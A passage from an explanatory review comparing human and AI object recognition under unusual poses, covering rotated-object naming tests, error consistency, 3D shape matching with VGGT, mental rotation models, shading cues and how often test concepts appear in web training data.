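The researchers took 3D models of 51 kinds of object from Sketchfab, a website for sharing them. Each object needed a clear upright pose and had to look different from different sides, which ruled out pens and balls. EfficientNet-L2 (2020) also had to name each object correctly when it was upright. This network had the smallest drop in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*.

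They then rendered each object in 180 random rotations, without a background, and ran the pictures through EfficientNet-L2. For each object, they kept one rotated picture that the network recognised and one that it did not, except for six objects that it recognised in every rotation. The final set had 147 pictures: 51 upright, 51 rotated that the network had recognised, and 45 rotated that it had not.

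Each question offered two names for a picture, one right and one wrong, such as "stretcher" and "matchstick". If EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified the picture, the wrong name was the label the network had given it. Otherwise, it was usually the network's second-ranked label.

The 24 participants were students in Finland, aged 19 to 54. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. A mask of flickering coloured squares followed, then the two names appeared, and participants could take as long as they liked to choose. Each person saw an object in only one pose, so seeing a violin upright could not help them recognise it end-on. Afterwards, they went through the same pictures again with no mask and no time limit, and took two seconds on average to answer.

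The researchers gave the same choices to five vision networks: ViT (2020), BEiT (2021), Swin (2021), ConvNeXt (2022) and SWAG (2022). For each picture, they took whichever of the two names scored higher in the network's final layer as its answer. They also tested seven vision-language models (VLMs). Six received the picture with a short written question and answered in words. The seventh, SigLIP, scores how well text fits an image, so they took the higher-scoring name.

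### Accuracy on upright and rotated objects

The table gives the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks (2020–2022), average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 98.0% | 96.6% |
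| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP (2023) | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 with vision (2023) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. The vision networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points. Even the best of them, SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, correctly identified only 70.1% of the rotated objects.

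These scores overstate recognition because guessing alone gives 50%. If observers choose at random whenever they fail to recognise an object, the share they recognise is twice the amount by which their score exceeds 50%. That gives 34% for the vision networks, 40% for people at 40 milliseconds, 70% for GPT-4o and 77% for people at 150 milliseconds. These figures are rough because the wrong names were often tempting, so observers may not have guessed at random.

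There were only 96 rotated pictures, so small differences between models mean little. Gemini 1.5 Flash made about two errors, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 93% to 99% for its accuracy. It may therefore be as good as people with unlimited time, or slightly worse. The five-point gap between GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 is about five pictures. Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing on the rotated objects, although its score on upright ones shows that it could do the task.

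The wording of the question had a small effect. When the researchers tried a second wording on the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had got wrong, GPT-4o's score rose from 76% to 78% and Gemini's fell from 95% to 91%, a change of one or two answers for each model. Swapping the order of the two names made no difference.

The comparison covers no model newer than 2024, and no one seems to have published a retest of these images on models from 2025 or 2026. A retest could show whether the GPT and Claude families have caught up, but Gemini's score was already too high to rise much. To compare current models with people, researchers would probably need a harder task, such as naming the object without a list of choices.

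### Images chosen through one network's mistakes

EfficientNet-L2 had failed on almost half of the rotated pictures, and other networks tend to fail on the same ones. The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had recognised and 54.2% on those it had not. Ollikka and colleagues reply that people also did better than the vision networks on the pictures EfficientNet-L2 had recognised, with people nearly 100% correct and the best network at 82%. They add that EfficientNet-L2 fails on about 14.5% of random poses, so they did not have to search for rare failures.

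This answers the objection that the networks fail only on pictures chosen to defeat them. But the average of 67.1% still depends on the mix of pictures. If 14.5% of them had been EfficientNet-L2's failures, as in a random sample, the networks would have averaged

$$0.855 \times 80.0 + 0.145 \times 54.2 = 76.3\%$$

That is well below the score of people with unlimited time, but above the 69.8% that people scored at 40 milliseconds. The 40-millisecond score did not differ significantly between the two groups of pictures. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that a 40-millisecond limit brings people down to the level of the networks. With a random sample of poses, the limit might have brought people below the networks. The calculation is approximate because the 14.5% figure comes from earlier tests, in which the researchers used different objects and turned them about one axis at a time.

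Another objection is that the objects were computer-generated and had nothing around them, unlike the photographs that networks learn from. Ollikka and colleagues point out that they compared each object with a rotated version of itself, rendered in the same way, so only the rotation can explain the drop. They also tested the networks on the same objects tilted by 10 degrees, and accuracy ranged from 91.1% to 100%, so the networks could recognise rendered objects, at least near their usual poses. A road around an overturned bus would give both people and models a clue, but it remains unclear how much a real setting would help.

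The study had few participants, but the effects of viewing time were much larger than chance would explain. The small sample is a bigger problem for working out which rotations people find hard, and Ollikka and colleagues call this the study's main limitation. They could not show one person the same object at many angles, because recognising it once makes it easier to recognise again. From the errors at 40 milliseconds, they suggest that people have trouble when an object's long axis points towards them, as with a corkscrew seen end-on, or when a telltale part such as a watch face is hidden. But people also failed to recognise a parachute rotated only in the picture plane.

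### Second thoughts and unknown training data

Offering a choice of two names may help people in a way that cannot help a vision network. Someone who could not recognise the object in a picture may reinterpret their memory of it after reading "stretcher". A vision network has already scored all 1,000 of its categories, and the researchers only compare two of those scores.

Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, noting that VLMs receive the names together with the picture and could use them as people do. This might explain why most VLMs did better than the vision networks. But SigLIP processes the picture without reference to the names and did about as well as GPT-4o, so a model can reach 84% without using the names as people do.

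Differences in training data are another possible explanation, but the companies have published little about that data. Gemini may have been trained on more pictures, or on more pictures of rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues also suggest that its training data may have included the test objects, which are publicly available on Sketchfab. Michalkiewicz and colleagues cite an earlier study, Omniview, in which the robustness of VLMs varied considerably with the viewpoints in their training data.

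If Gemini had already seen these 3D models from many sides, its 97.7% score would be weak evidence of generalisation. Repeating the test with newly made objects would show whether the score depends on having seen the models before. People have a similar advantage, because they have handled corkscrews and watches and seen them from many angles.

### Measuring whether observers fail on the same images

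People who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the vision networks, but the two groups may have failed on different objects. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, a measure of how much two groups' errors fall on the same items. It adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters, and is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

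Suppose two observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares this with the share on which they actually agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If a person gets 90% of the images right and a network gets 70%, the agreement expected by chance is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. If they agree on 70% of the images, error consistency is $(0.70 - 0.66)/(1 - 0.66) = 0.12$. A value of 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts, a negative value means that they agree less often than that, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

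The person and the network in this example could not reach an error consistency of 1, because their accuracies differ by 20 points and they must therefore disagree on at least 20% of the images. Even the maximum agreement of 80% would give an error consistency of only 0.41. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that low values can therefore reflect a difference in accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that this partly explains the low consistency between people and models in earlier work.

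People do not agree perfectly with each other either. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares people and models on a visual grouping task, error consistency between pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 and averaged 0.489. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models on distorted images.

### Do networks and hurried people make the same mistakes?

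Ollikka and colleagues calculated error consistency for the rotated pictures. No participant had seen every picture, so the researchers combined the 12 people from the 40-millisecond test into four groups of three, with each group covering every picture once. The five vision networks were significantly more consistent with each other than with the groups of people. The networks and the people had almost the same average accuracy, so unequal accuracy cannot explain this result.

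Guessing might explain part of it, however. If two people recognise exactly the same 40% of the pictures and guess on the rest, each will score 70%, and they will agree on 70%. Agreement expected by chance is 58%, so their error consistency is only $0.12/0.42 = 0.29$, even though they recognise the same objects. A vision network gives the same answer every time, so two networks can reach much higher values. People who see a picture for 40 milliseconds probably guess often, which lowers their consistency with any other observer.

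The study also has statistical problems. Its significance test treats 30 pairs of observers as independent, although each network belongs to eight of the pairs. Klein and colleagues list it among the studies that give no confidence intervals for error consistency. In their simulations, a 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, and it would be about 0.4 wide with 96. When they reanalysed other comparisons of people and models, the general difference between the two held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

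A simpler comparison gives stronger evidence that people and networks fail on different pictures. The five vision networks scored 26 points lower on the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had got wrong than on those it had got right. People who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds showed no significant difference, although they made enough errors for a large difference to show. The networks may fail on similar pictures partly because they all learned ImageNet's categories from the same photographs.

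Most VLMs resembled the vision networks in this respect. The difference between the two groups of pictures was 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18 for GPT-4o. It was less than 5 points for both Gemini models and Claude 3 Opus, but the Gemini models made too few errors to show a large difference, and Claude 3 Opus was close to guessing on both groups.

Ollikka and colleagues examined individual pictures for possible causes of the different errors. All the vision networks mislabelled the stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches. Most people identified it correctly, even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which has the outline of a lampshade, while the networks could use the fine pattern on its body. The researchers suggest that people rely on an object's overall structure and networks on its details. They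 base this on their own reading of a few examples and acknowledge that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

### Why people need more time

When viewing time rose from 40 to 150 milliseconds, accuracy rose by 18.6 points on rotated objects and 7.8 points on upright ones. Removing the time limit added another 10.5 points for rotated objects and none for upright ones. Mayo and colleagues had also found that people take much longer to recognise some photographs than others. Ollikka and colleagues discuss three possible reasons for the extra time.

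The simplest explanation is that the brain has to gather evidence. Signals from the eye are noisy, and a longer look averages out some of the noise. Different kinds of information, such as coarse outlines and fine details, also reach the brain's visual areas at different times. An upright chair may be recognisable from the first signals to arrive, while a chair seen from below may need more.

Another possibility is recurrence within the visual system, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. According to research that Ollikka and colleagues cite, visual signals travel mainly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds, and recurrent processing starts after that. This feedback seems to help the brain group features and fill in hidden parts. The five vision networks are feed-forward, meaning they process an image in a fixed number of steps, so more viewing time would not help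 them.

The third explanation is that the visual system exchanges information with other parts of the brain. Frontal and parietal areas direct attention and eye movements, and the medial temporal lobe may combine what a person sees in several glances. Researchers think these exchanges begin at least 150 milliseconds after the first glance.

The timing counts against this third explanation for the first part of the improvement. People improved most between 40 and 150 milliseconds, before exchanges with other areas probably begin. Recurrence within the visual system fits this period better. In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) report that signals from the last main stage of object processing take about 40 to 60 milliseconds to return to an intermediate stage and about 80 to 120 milliseconds to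 return to the first. A mask after 40 milliseconds could interrupt both return signals, while a mask after 150 milliseconds would probably come too late.

But these results do not separate recurrence from evidence gathering, because a longer exposure gives the brain both more time and more information. Ollikka and colleagues note that the two explanations are compatible, since recurrent circuits could be how the brain gathers evidence. An experiment could separate time from information by showing every picture for 40 milliseconds and varying only the delay before the mask. If people did better with a longer delay, that would show that extra processing time helps even without a longer look at the picture.

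The final 10.5 points are harder to interpret. With no time limit, people could move their eyes across the object, which fits the third explanation. However, they were also seeing the picture for the second time, with no mask, and could read the two names while looking at it. Someone who knows the answer is either a stretcher or a matchstick can look for wheels. Ollikka and colleagues think the earlier viewing made little difference because the task was so easy without a time limit, but this does not address the effect of the names.

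Ollikka and colleagues suggest that recurrence might make networks better at recognising unusual poses, though they know of no attempt to test this. Recurrence would not necessarily make the networks' errors more humanlike. Geirhos and colleagues' study of error consistency included CORnet-S (2019), a recurrent network modelled on primate vision. On line drawings, silhouettes and images with misleading textures, its pattern of errors was much like that of the feed-forward ResNet-50.

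### Earlier studies that found agreement

In 2016, the same group published two studies in which people and networks seemed much more alike. In *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) rendered cars, ships, motorcycles and animals at different sizes and positions, and rotated them in the picture plane and in depth by up to 90 degrees in either direction. In most experiments, people saw each picture for 25 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 25 milliseconds, then a mask. The study used data from 89 people and two networks, AlexNet (2012) and a 19-layer network (2014).

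Rotation in depth was the hardest change for people, followed by size, rotation in the picture plane and position. When objects were not rotated in depth and backgrounds were plain, people were right about 95% of the time, however much the other properties varied. With natural backgrounds, removing rotation in depth raised people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points at the highest level of variation. The networks also had most trouble with rotation in depth and changes in size, and were more accurate than people overall.

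In the other study, 26 people and eight deep networks, including the 19-layer one, sorted similar pictures, with aeroplanes added. At the highest level of variation, with natural backgrounds, two of the seven smaller networks matched people and the 19-layer network did better. People mostly confused ships with aeroplanes, while the networks tended to confuse other pairs, but three of the networks differed from people by no more than people differed from each other.

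Training is probably the main reason for the contrast with Ollikka and colleagues. In the 2016 studies, the researchers attached a new classifier to each network instead of using the network's own outputs. They trained the classifier on at least 1,200 pictures with the same range of rotations as the test, so the test poses were in-distribution. Each kind of object had only about sixteen 3D models, so many of the same models must have appeared in both the training and test pictures. Ollikka and colleagues gave their networks no examples of rotated objects from the test set.

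The studies also measured different kinds of agreement. Suppose a person and a network both lose 20 points when objects rotate in depth and 2 points when they change position. They agree on which change is harder but may fail on completely different pictures. Kheradpisheh and colleagues similarly note that networks and people can have the same difficulties without handling them in the same way. They also say they did not test how much either depends on having already seen cars and ships from various angles.

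### Telling how far an object has turned

Tests of rotation in newer VLMs mostly measure something other than recognition. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested 12 VLMs, dating from 2024 to March 2026, on pairs of photographs of the same product on a turntable. The camera took a picture every 5 degrees, so the researchers knew the exact angle between any two views. They used 73 products and removed those whose symmetry made their orientation unclear. The products turned about a vertical axis, so no picture showed an object upside down.

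In one task, the models had to say whether the object had turned at all. In another, they had to classify the turn as small (under 60 degrees), medium (60 to 120) or large (over 120). In others, they had to say whether it was below, equal to or above 90 degrees, or choose the exact angle from nine possibilities. The table gives the accuracy of all 12 models together, three individual models and people.

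| Observer | Turned or not | Small, medium or large | Below, equal to or above 90° | Exact angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 VLMs | 87.8% | 40.5% | 37.9% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 97.9% | 53.1% | 40.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 99.2% | 42.0% | 37.9% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 99.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 24.7% |
| People | 100% | 88.9% | 93.3% | 56.5% |

Guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time in the two tasks with three possible answers and 11.1% of the time for the exact angle. Most models therefore did only slightly better than chance when they had to judge the size of a turn.

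The models may not have needed to understand rotation to get their high scores for detecting a turn. If an object has not turned, the two photographs are probably identical, so a model only has to detect whether they differ. Biederman had criticised matching tasks with people for a similar reason.

Wang and colleagues examined three of the models more closely. In the nine-choice task, these models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees 91.8% to 99.6% of the time, although those angles were correct in only a third of cases. The models gave almost the same range of answers without the pictures, so the preference seems to come largely from language. The pictures did help them recognise when the angle was zero. People often missed the exact angle too, but their answers were usually close, such as 30 degrees instead of 45.

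The models' internal responses contained more information about the angle than their answers did. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the size of the turn from these responses, and it distinguished small, medium and large turns better than the models did. They then built a small program that reads the approximate angle from a model's visual responses and adds it to the question as text. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on that task from 40.7% to 66.7% without changing the model.

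These results are compatible with Gemini's high score on rotated objects, even apart from the difference in models, because naming an object and judging its rotation require different information. An observer can name a chair from any side without attending to its orientation, but has to compare its orientation in two views to say how far it has turned. A system that discarded all information about viewpoint could name every object correctly and still have to guess the angle. Someone could also measure the rotation of an unfamiliar machine by following one bolt, without knowing what the machine was.

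*RotBench* (2025) tests the separate ability to identify how far a photograph has been rotated in the picture plane. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, tried 50 images, each rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Both models were right at all three angles for only five images. Some of their failures had little to do with recognising objects. For example, in a photograph taken from directly overhead, a slight tilt of the camera may be the only clue to which way is up.

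A model that reads rotated text well can still fail to predict how text will look after rotation. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine VLMs on pictures of short strings that still make sense upside down, such as "86", which becomes "98". Qwen3-VL-8B read 94.7% of the strings correctly when shown the rotated picture. When shown only the original and asked what the string would become, it was right 2.05% of the time, and the best of the nine models reached only 6.14%. The models also had difficulty when the strings were given as typed text, so the problem is not purely visual.

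## Matching 3D shapes across viewpoints

An observer who sees four legs and a flat panel can answer "chair" without working out its exact shape. Matching tasks test knowledge of shape more directly. In an odd-one-out task, the observer sees two images of one object from different viewpoints and one image of another object, and picks the odd one out. In a match-to-sample task, the observer sees one image and chooses which of two others shows the same object. Neither task requires naming the object, and if every image shows a chair, knowing what chairs are hardly helps.

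In earlier work, image networks matched people's choices well when the objects came from different categories, but not when they came from the same one. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* (O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and therefore always pairs objects from one category, such as two lamps, shown from random points on the view sphere. In a match-to-sample task with no time limit, 200 people were right 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained on ImageNet averaged about 70%, and DINOv2, which learns from photographs without labels, averaged 73%.

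### A benchmark of matching tasks

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MOCHI, a benchmark of just over 2,000 sets of three images taken from several experiments. Some images show everyday objects, including chairs placed on unrelated backgrounds such as a mountain range. Others show abstract shapes that nobody could have seen before. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials.

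Because the benchmark mixes tasks with two and three possible answers, the researchers converted accuracy $a$ to a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance, where $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing:

$$s = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Humans scored about 78% on average, corrected for guessing. In a three-way choice, that means being right 85% of the time, since $(0.85 - 0.33)/0.67 \approx 0.78$. The largest version of DINOv2 scored 44%, three versions of CLIP scored 23% to 33%, and a model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures did no better than guessing. DINOv2's largest version has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest one tested, but scored only about 12 points higher.

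The researchers trained a simple classifier on similar image sets to tell from a model's responses whether two images showed the same object. This gave the models some help with the task, and the researchers chose the method because it produced the best results.

However, they used only the responses of the models' final layers, which may contain less information about shape than those of earlier layers. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, tested every layer of several models. They trained classifiers to tell whether a second image showed the first object rotated or its mirror image. The middle layers usually gave better results than the last. But when shapes made of cubes could appear from any height as well as any side, only the largest version of DINOv3 tested had any success, and only in one or two layers.

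People took longer over the image sets that DINOv2 got wrong. Bonnen and colleagues also recorded eye movements for some of the images and found that different people looked at the same parts of an object. The parts that DINOv2 weighted most heavily matched the parts people looked at no better than chance. The researchers suggest that people do better because they can look at one part after another. They cite experiments in which people who saw the images for less than a tenth of a second did only about as well as vision models. Ollikka and colleagues found much the same for naming.

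### Learning from several views of a scene

O'Connell and colleagues tried to improve networks by training them to connect different views of the same object, using about 30,000 3D models from 13 categories. The networks came close to human accuracy on new objects from these categories but fell short of it on categories left out of training. Versions trained on one view at a time did worse than even ordinary ImageNet networks.

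*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) used models trained on whole scenes instead of separate objects. The most successful, VGGT, receives photographs of a scene taken from different places and learns to predict where each camera was and how far away the surface at each pixel is. Its training data include the correct camera positions and distances, but its design contains no rules of geometry.

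VGGT also produces a confidence value for the depth it predicts at each pixel. If the confidence is $c$ and the prediction is wrong by $e$, the main part of the training penalty for that pixel is

$$L = c\,e - \alpha \log c$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, but low confidence carries a penalty of its own. The penalty is smallest when $c = \alpha/e$, so the model learns to give high confidence where it is likely to make small errors.

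Two views of one object have many points in common, which helps the model work out depth. Two different objects have few, so confidence should be lower. The researchers used this difference to get an answer without training the model on the task:

1. Give VGGT each of the three possible pairs of images.
2. Average its confidence over all the pixels in each pair.
3. For each image, average the values of the two pairs that include it, and choose the image with the lowest result.

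Suppose the two views of one object, A and A′, give a confidence of 5 when paired, while the other object, B, gives 3 with A and 2 with A′. The averages are 4 for A, 3.5 for A′ and 2.5 for B, so the answer is B. With three images, the lowest average always belongs to the image left out of the pair with the highest confidence.

On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the published figures are compatible with VGGT scoring anywhere from about 1 point below people to about 9 points above them. VGGT also did about as well as people on abstract shapes. That is better evidence of generalisation than its results on chairs and tables, which its training scenes probably showed from many sides. However, the study groups results by type of object, not by how unusual the views were.

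DINOv2-Large, the image model that supplies VGGT's input features, scored only 28.5% when the researchers directly compared its final responses to the three images. In the 2024 study, it had scored 40% with a trained classifier. Since VGGT works from DINOv2's features, they must contain much of the information needed to match the objects, even though a simple comparison does not extract it. VGGT also processes two images together, while DINOv2 processes each one separately, so the gap between their scores cannot be attributed solely to training on depth and camera position.

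That kind of training does not guarantee success either. The researchers tested four models trained on several views, and only VGGT reached human accuracy.

### Difficulty and reaction time

VGGT's confidence also helped predict which image sets people would find hard. For each set, Bonnen and colleagues took the confidence for the pair that the model judged to match and subtracted the average for the other two pairs. They then divided the sets into 30 groups, ordered by this margin. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest margins and 92.5% in the group with the largest.

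To compare the model with human reaction times, the researchers measured the similarity of its internal responses to the images at each of its 24 layers. The "solution layer" is the earliest layer at which this comparison gives the right answer and keeps giving it in every later layer. When they grouped image sets by solution layer, average reaction times ranged from about 3.2 to 4.2 seconds, rising by about 31 milliseconds per layer.

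These group averages don't show most of the variation between individual image sets. After taking confidence into account, the researchers found a correlation of only 0.16 between solution layer and reaction time, which explains about 2.5% of the remaining variation. They acknowledge that the link may arise because the same images are hard for both people and the model, even if the two solve the task differently. People move their eyes between the images for several seconds, while VGGT passes each pair through its layers once.

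Matching images also differs from recognising an object from memory. *Perirhinal Contributions to Human Visual Perception* used an odd-one-out task in a brain-imaging study because the images stay on the screen, so people have nothing to memorise. Someone who comes across an overturned bus has to rely on memory, because there is no upright bus beside it for comparison. VGGT's score does not show that the model could name the bus or recognise it the next day.

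VGGT also learned from measurements that ordinary image classifiers never receive, including the correct depth of every point. People get similar information from having two eyes and sensing their own movements, but they are never given the correct depths. The result therefore shows that a general network can learn to match shapes at about human level with this information, but not that it could do so from photographs alone.

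### Mental rotation in virtual reality

VGGT can match two views without rotating either, but people may solve some matching tasks by mental rotation. In 1971, Shepard and Metzler showed people two pictures of shapes built from cubes and asked whether the shapes were the same or mirror images. Response times rose in proportion to the angle between the shapes, as if people were turning one of them at about 60 degrees a second. Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation in the picture plane.

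In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) repeated this task in virtual reality with 19 people, four of whom they later excluded. The shapes differed by 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees about a vertical axis. In one version, participants could only look. In the other, they could turn one shape with a thumbstick, but the shape disappeared while it moved, so they could not watch for when the two matched. Accuracy was 91.1% without the thumbstick and 95.3% with it.

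When the shapes matched and they answered correctly, participants made an average of only 1.05 turns per trial. A typical turn was large, about 73 degrees, and usually left the shapes within 45 degrees of each other. The researchers concluded that people do not need to line the shapes up exactly. People may describe a shape roughly, as a series of steps from cube to cube such as "up, up, left, back". This description could stay the same over a quarter turn and then change.

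One model of mental rotation has three parts. The first turns a picture into a three-dimensional representation that the model can rotate. The second converts that representation into a series of steps from cube to cube. The third compares the descriptions of the two shapes and either outputs "same" or "mirror image", or rotates one representation by 90 or 180 degrees and compares again. On shapes left out of training, the model was right 96.1% of the time.

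For matching shapes, it made no turns at 0 degrees, an average of 0.71 at 60 degrees and 1.03 at both 120 and 180 degrees. The quarter-turn descriptions explain this pattern, because two views 60 degrees apart have about a $60/90 = 67\%$ chance of falling in different quarters, while views at least 90 degrees apart always do. If each turn takes the same time, response times should rise up to about 90 degrees and then level off. This does not explain why people without the thumbstick were slower at 180 degrees than at 120. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that larger turns may take the brain longer.

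The similar number of turns is weak evidence that people and the model work in the same way, because the researchers designed the model around what people did with the thumbstick. The model also tended to fail on different trials from people, though people did not agree closely with each other either.

The model reached 97.0% accuracy without rotation when the researchers trained its last part to answer directly from the two descriptions. Rotation helped only when they reduced this part to a single layer, which scored 96.1% with rotation and 86.2% without it. Mental rotation may therefore let a simpler system solve the task, but a correct answer does not show that an observer used it.

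Ordinary networks trained on pairs of pictures learned the training shapes almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new ones, unless the shapes were rotated only in the picture plane. Cooper and colleagues had found a similar exception with aeroplanes. Khazoum and colleagues' model handles new shapes better, but only if they belong to the family of cube shapes it was trained on. Its second part alone learned from about 200,000 examples of that family, each paired with the correct description.

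General-purpose AI models also have difficulty with mental rotation. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), eight models scored between 3.5% and 40.1% on a task with 90-degree turns.

### Whether infants need mental rotation

If a network can pass a mental rotation test without rotating anything, an infant might too. In one common test, infants watch a shape turn back and forth through 240 degrees, then see either the same shape or its mirror image turn through the remaining 120 degrees. If infants look longer at one than the other, they can presumably tell the two apart. Researchers have reported that infants as young as three months pass, and have taken this as evidence of mental rotation.

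Aubret and Triesch (2025), in *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*, tested a simpler explanation. They trained a network on about 219,000 videos filmed around real objects, to roughly approximate an infant's experience of moving around things. They then showed it a cube shape over one range of angles and, without any rotation step, compared its responses with those to new views of the same shape and of its mirror image.

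If the test views began no more than 20 degrees beyond the familiar ones, the single closest match usually identified the right shape. Most of the infant experiments used gaps of this size. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel gave a similar pattern. Averaging the similarity over all the views did not work, so the result depends on how infants compare views.

With larger gaps, the network's responses made the mirror image seem more familiar than the original shape. This may explain why infants in one experiment looked longer at the familiar shape when the gap was 54 degrees. The experimenters suggested that the infants had switched from preferring new things to preferring familiar ones, but Aubret and Triesch suggest that the original shape may simply look newer from those angles. Their simulation used only five shapes and their mirror images, so the exact limit of 20 degrees is uncertain.

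In another test, an experimenter covers a toy on a turntable, turns it and uncovers it in the right position or a wrong one. Infants aged 14 to 16 months may look longer at the wrong position. Aubret and Triesch trained a network to recognise which rotation connects two views. It identified the right outcome for nearly all everyday objects, but failed with cube shapes turned by more than about 10 degrees.

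Whether this network performs mental rotation depends on the definition. Aubret and Triesch require a gradual transformation through intermediate positions, which their network cannot carry out in its three processing steps. By that standard, Khazoum and colleagues' model would not perform mental rotation either, because it jumps in quarter turns.

Aubret and Triesch leave open the possibility that infants can rotate mental images. They recommend testing children with cube shapes seen from views more than 20 degrees apart, where simple comparison fails. The network also saw more objects than a young child would, so an infant might not be able to use the same shortcuts.

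### Shading at canonical and noncanonical views

An observer can work out a solid shape from a flat picture using the object's outline, its shading and the shadows that one part casts on another. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested how much shading and shadows help people and networks name objects. They took 100 3D models in ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and telephones, and rendered each from 12 directions around it. They then covered each object with the texture of another, so that an elephant might have the pattern of a butterfly's wing. They made two versions of each picture, one with the shading and shadows and one with only the textured outline.

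The researchers classed views from the front or side as canonical and views from behind as noncanonical. About 130 students named the shapes from the ten categories. The five networks were three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and Swin. The table shows how much shading and shadows improved accuracy.

| Observer | Canonical views | Noncanonical views |
|---|---|---|
| People | no gain (95% with and without) | 9 points (from 85% to 94%) |
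| Five networks, average | 12 points | 8 points |

Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, which helps most when the outline is unclear. They suggest that networks process shading as another surface pattern, so it helps them most at views common in their training photographs.

The human pattern arose at least partly because people were already right 95% of the time on canonical outlines, so they had little room to improve. The networks named only 35% of all the outlines correctly, which left them much more room. The tasks also differed, because the researchers told people, but not the networks, to ignore the texture. A network that responded to the butterfly pattern on an elephant therefore got the shape wrong. Adding shading reduced the networks' texture-based answers from 27% to 19%, so some of their gain may come from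 texture having less influence.

The classification of views also does not separate rarity from missing information. A rear view of an elephant is less common in photographs, but it also hides the trunk. The experiment cannot show whether rarity or missing information matters more. It also included no views from below or of overturned objects.

After the researchers further trained all of ViT's parameters on shaded canonical pictures, it recognised 97.2% of noncanonical outlines, compared with 85% for people. The test used the same 100 3D models as the training, which makes this result less impressive. If the camera was level, an elephant's outline from behind would also be almost the mirror image of its outline from the front, which ViT had already seen.

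Retraining only ViT's last layer on the canonical pictures made its results more like those of people. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower for noncanonical views than for canonical ones when only the outline was visible, and 5.4 points lower with shading. For people, the differences were 9.6 and 1.2 points. ViT's existing features can therefore produce a weaker version of the human pattern when the last layer combines them differently.

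## Rare concepts and unfamiliar distortions in models trained on web data

An image can be unusual even when it shows an object from a typical view, either because the object is rare, such as a theodolite, or because the image is distorted, such as a blurred photograph of a mug on a table. Rare objects and distortions raise the same problem as rare views, because a model's training set of hundreds of millions of web pictures may already include them. Researchers call many tests of such models "zero-shot", which suggests that the categories are new to the model, but they may be common in its training data.

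### Counting concepts in the training data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often the things in such tests appear in training collections. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of tests. Most were objects, but some were scenes or actions. They counted each concept in three steps:

1. Search the captions for the concept. For a name of several words, such as "tropical kingbird", find the captions that contain all of them.
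2. Run RAM++, a program that tags the contents of images, to find the pictures that show the concept.
3. Count only the pictures that pass both searches.

The last step matters because captions often do not describe their pictures. In one collection of 15 million pictures from Flickr, 36% of the pictures had no concept in common with their captions.

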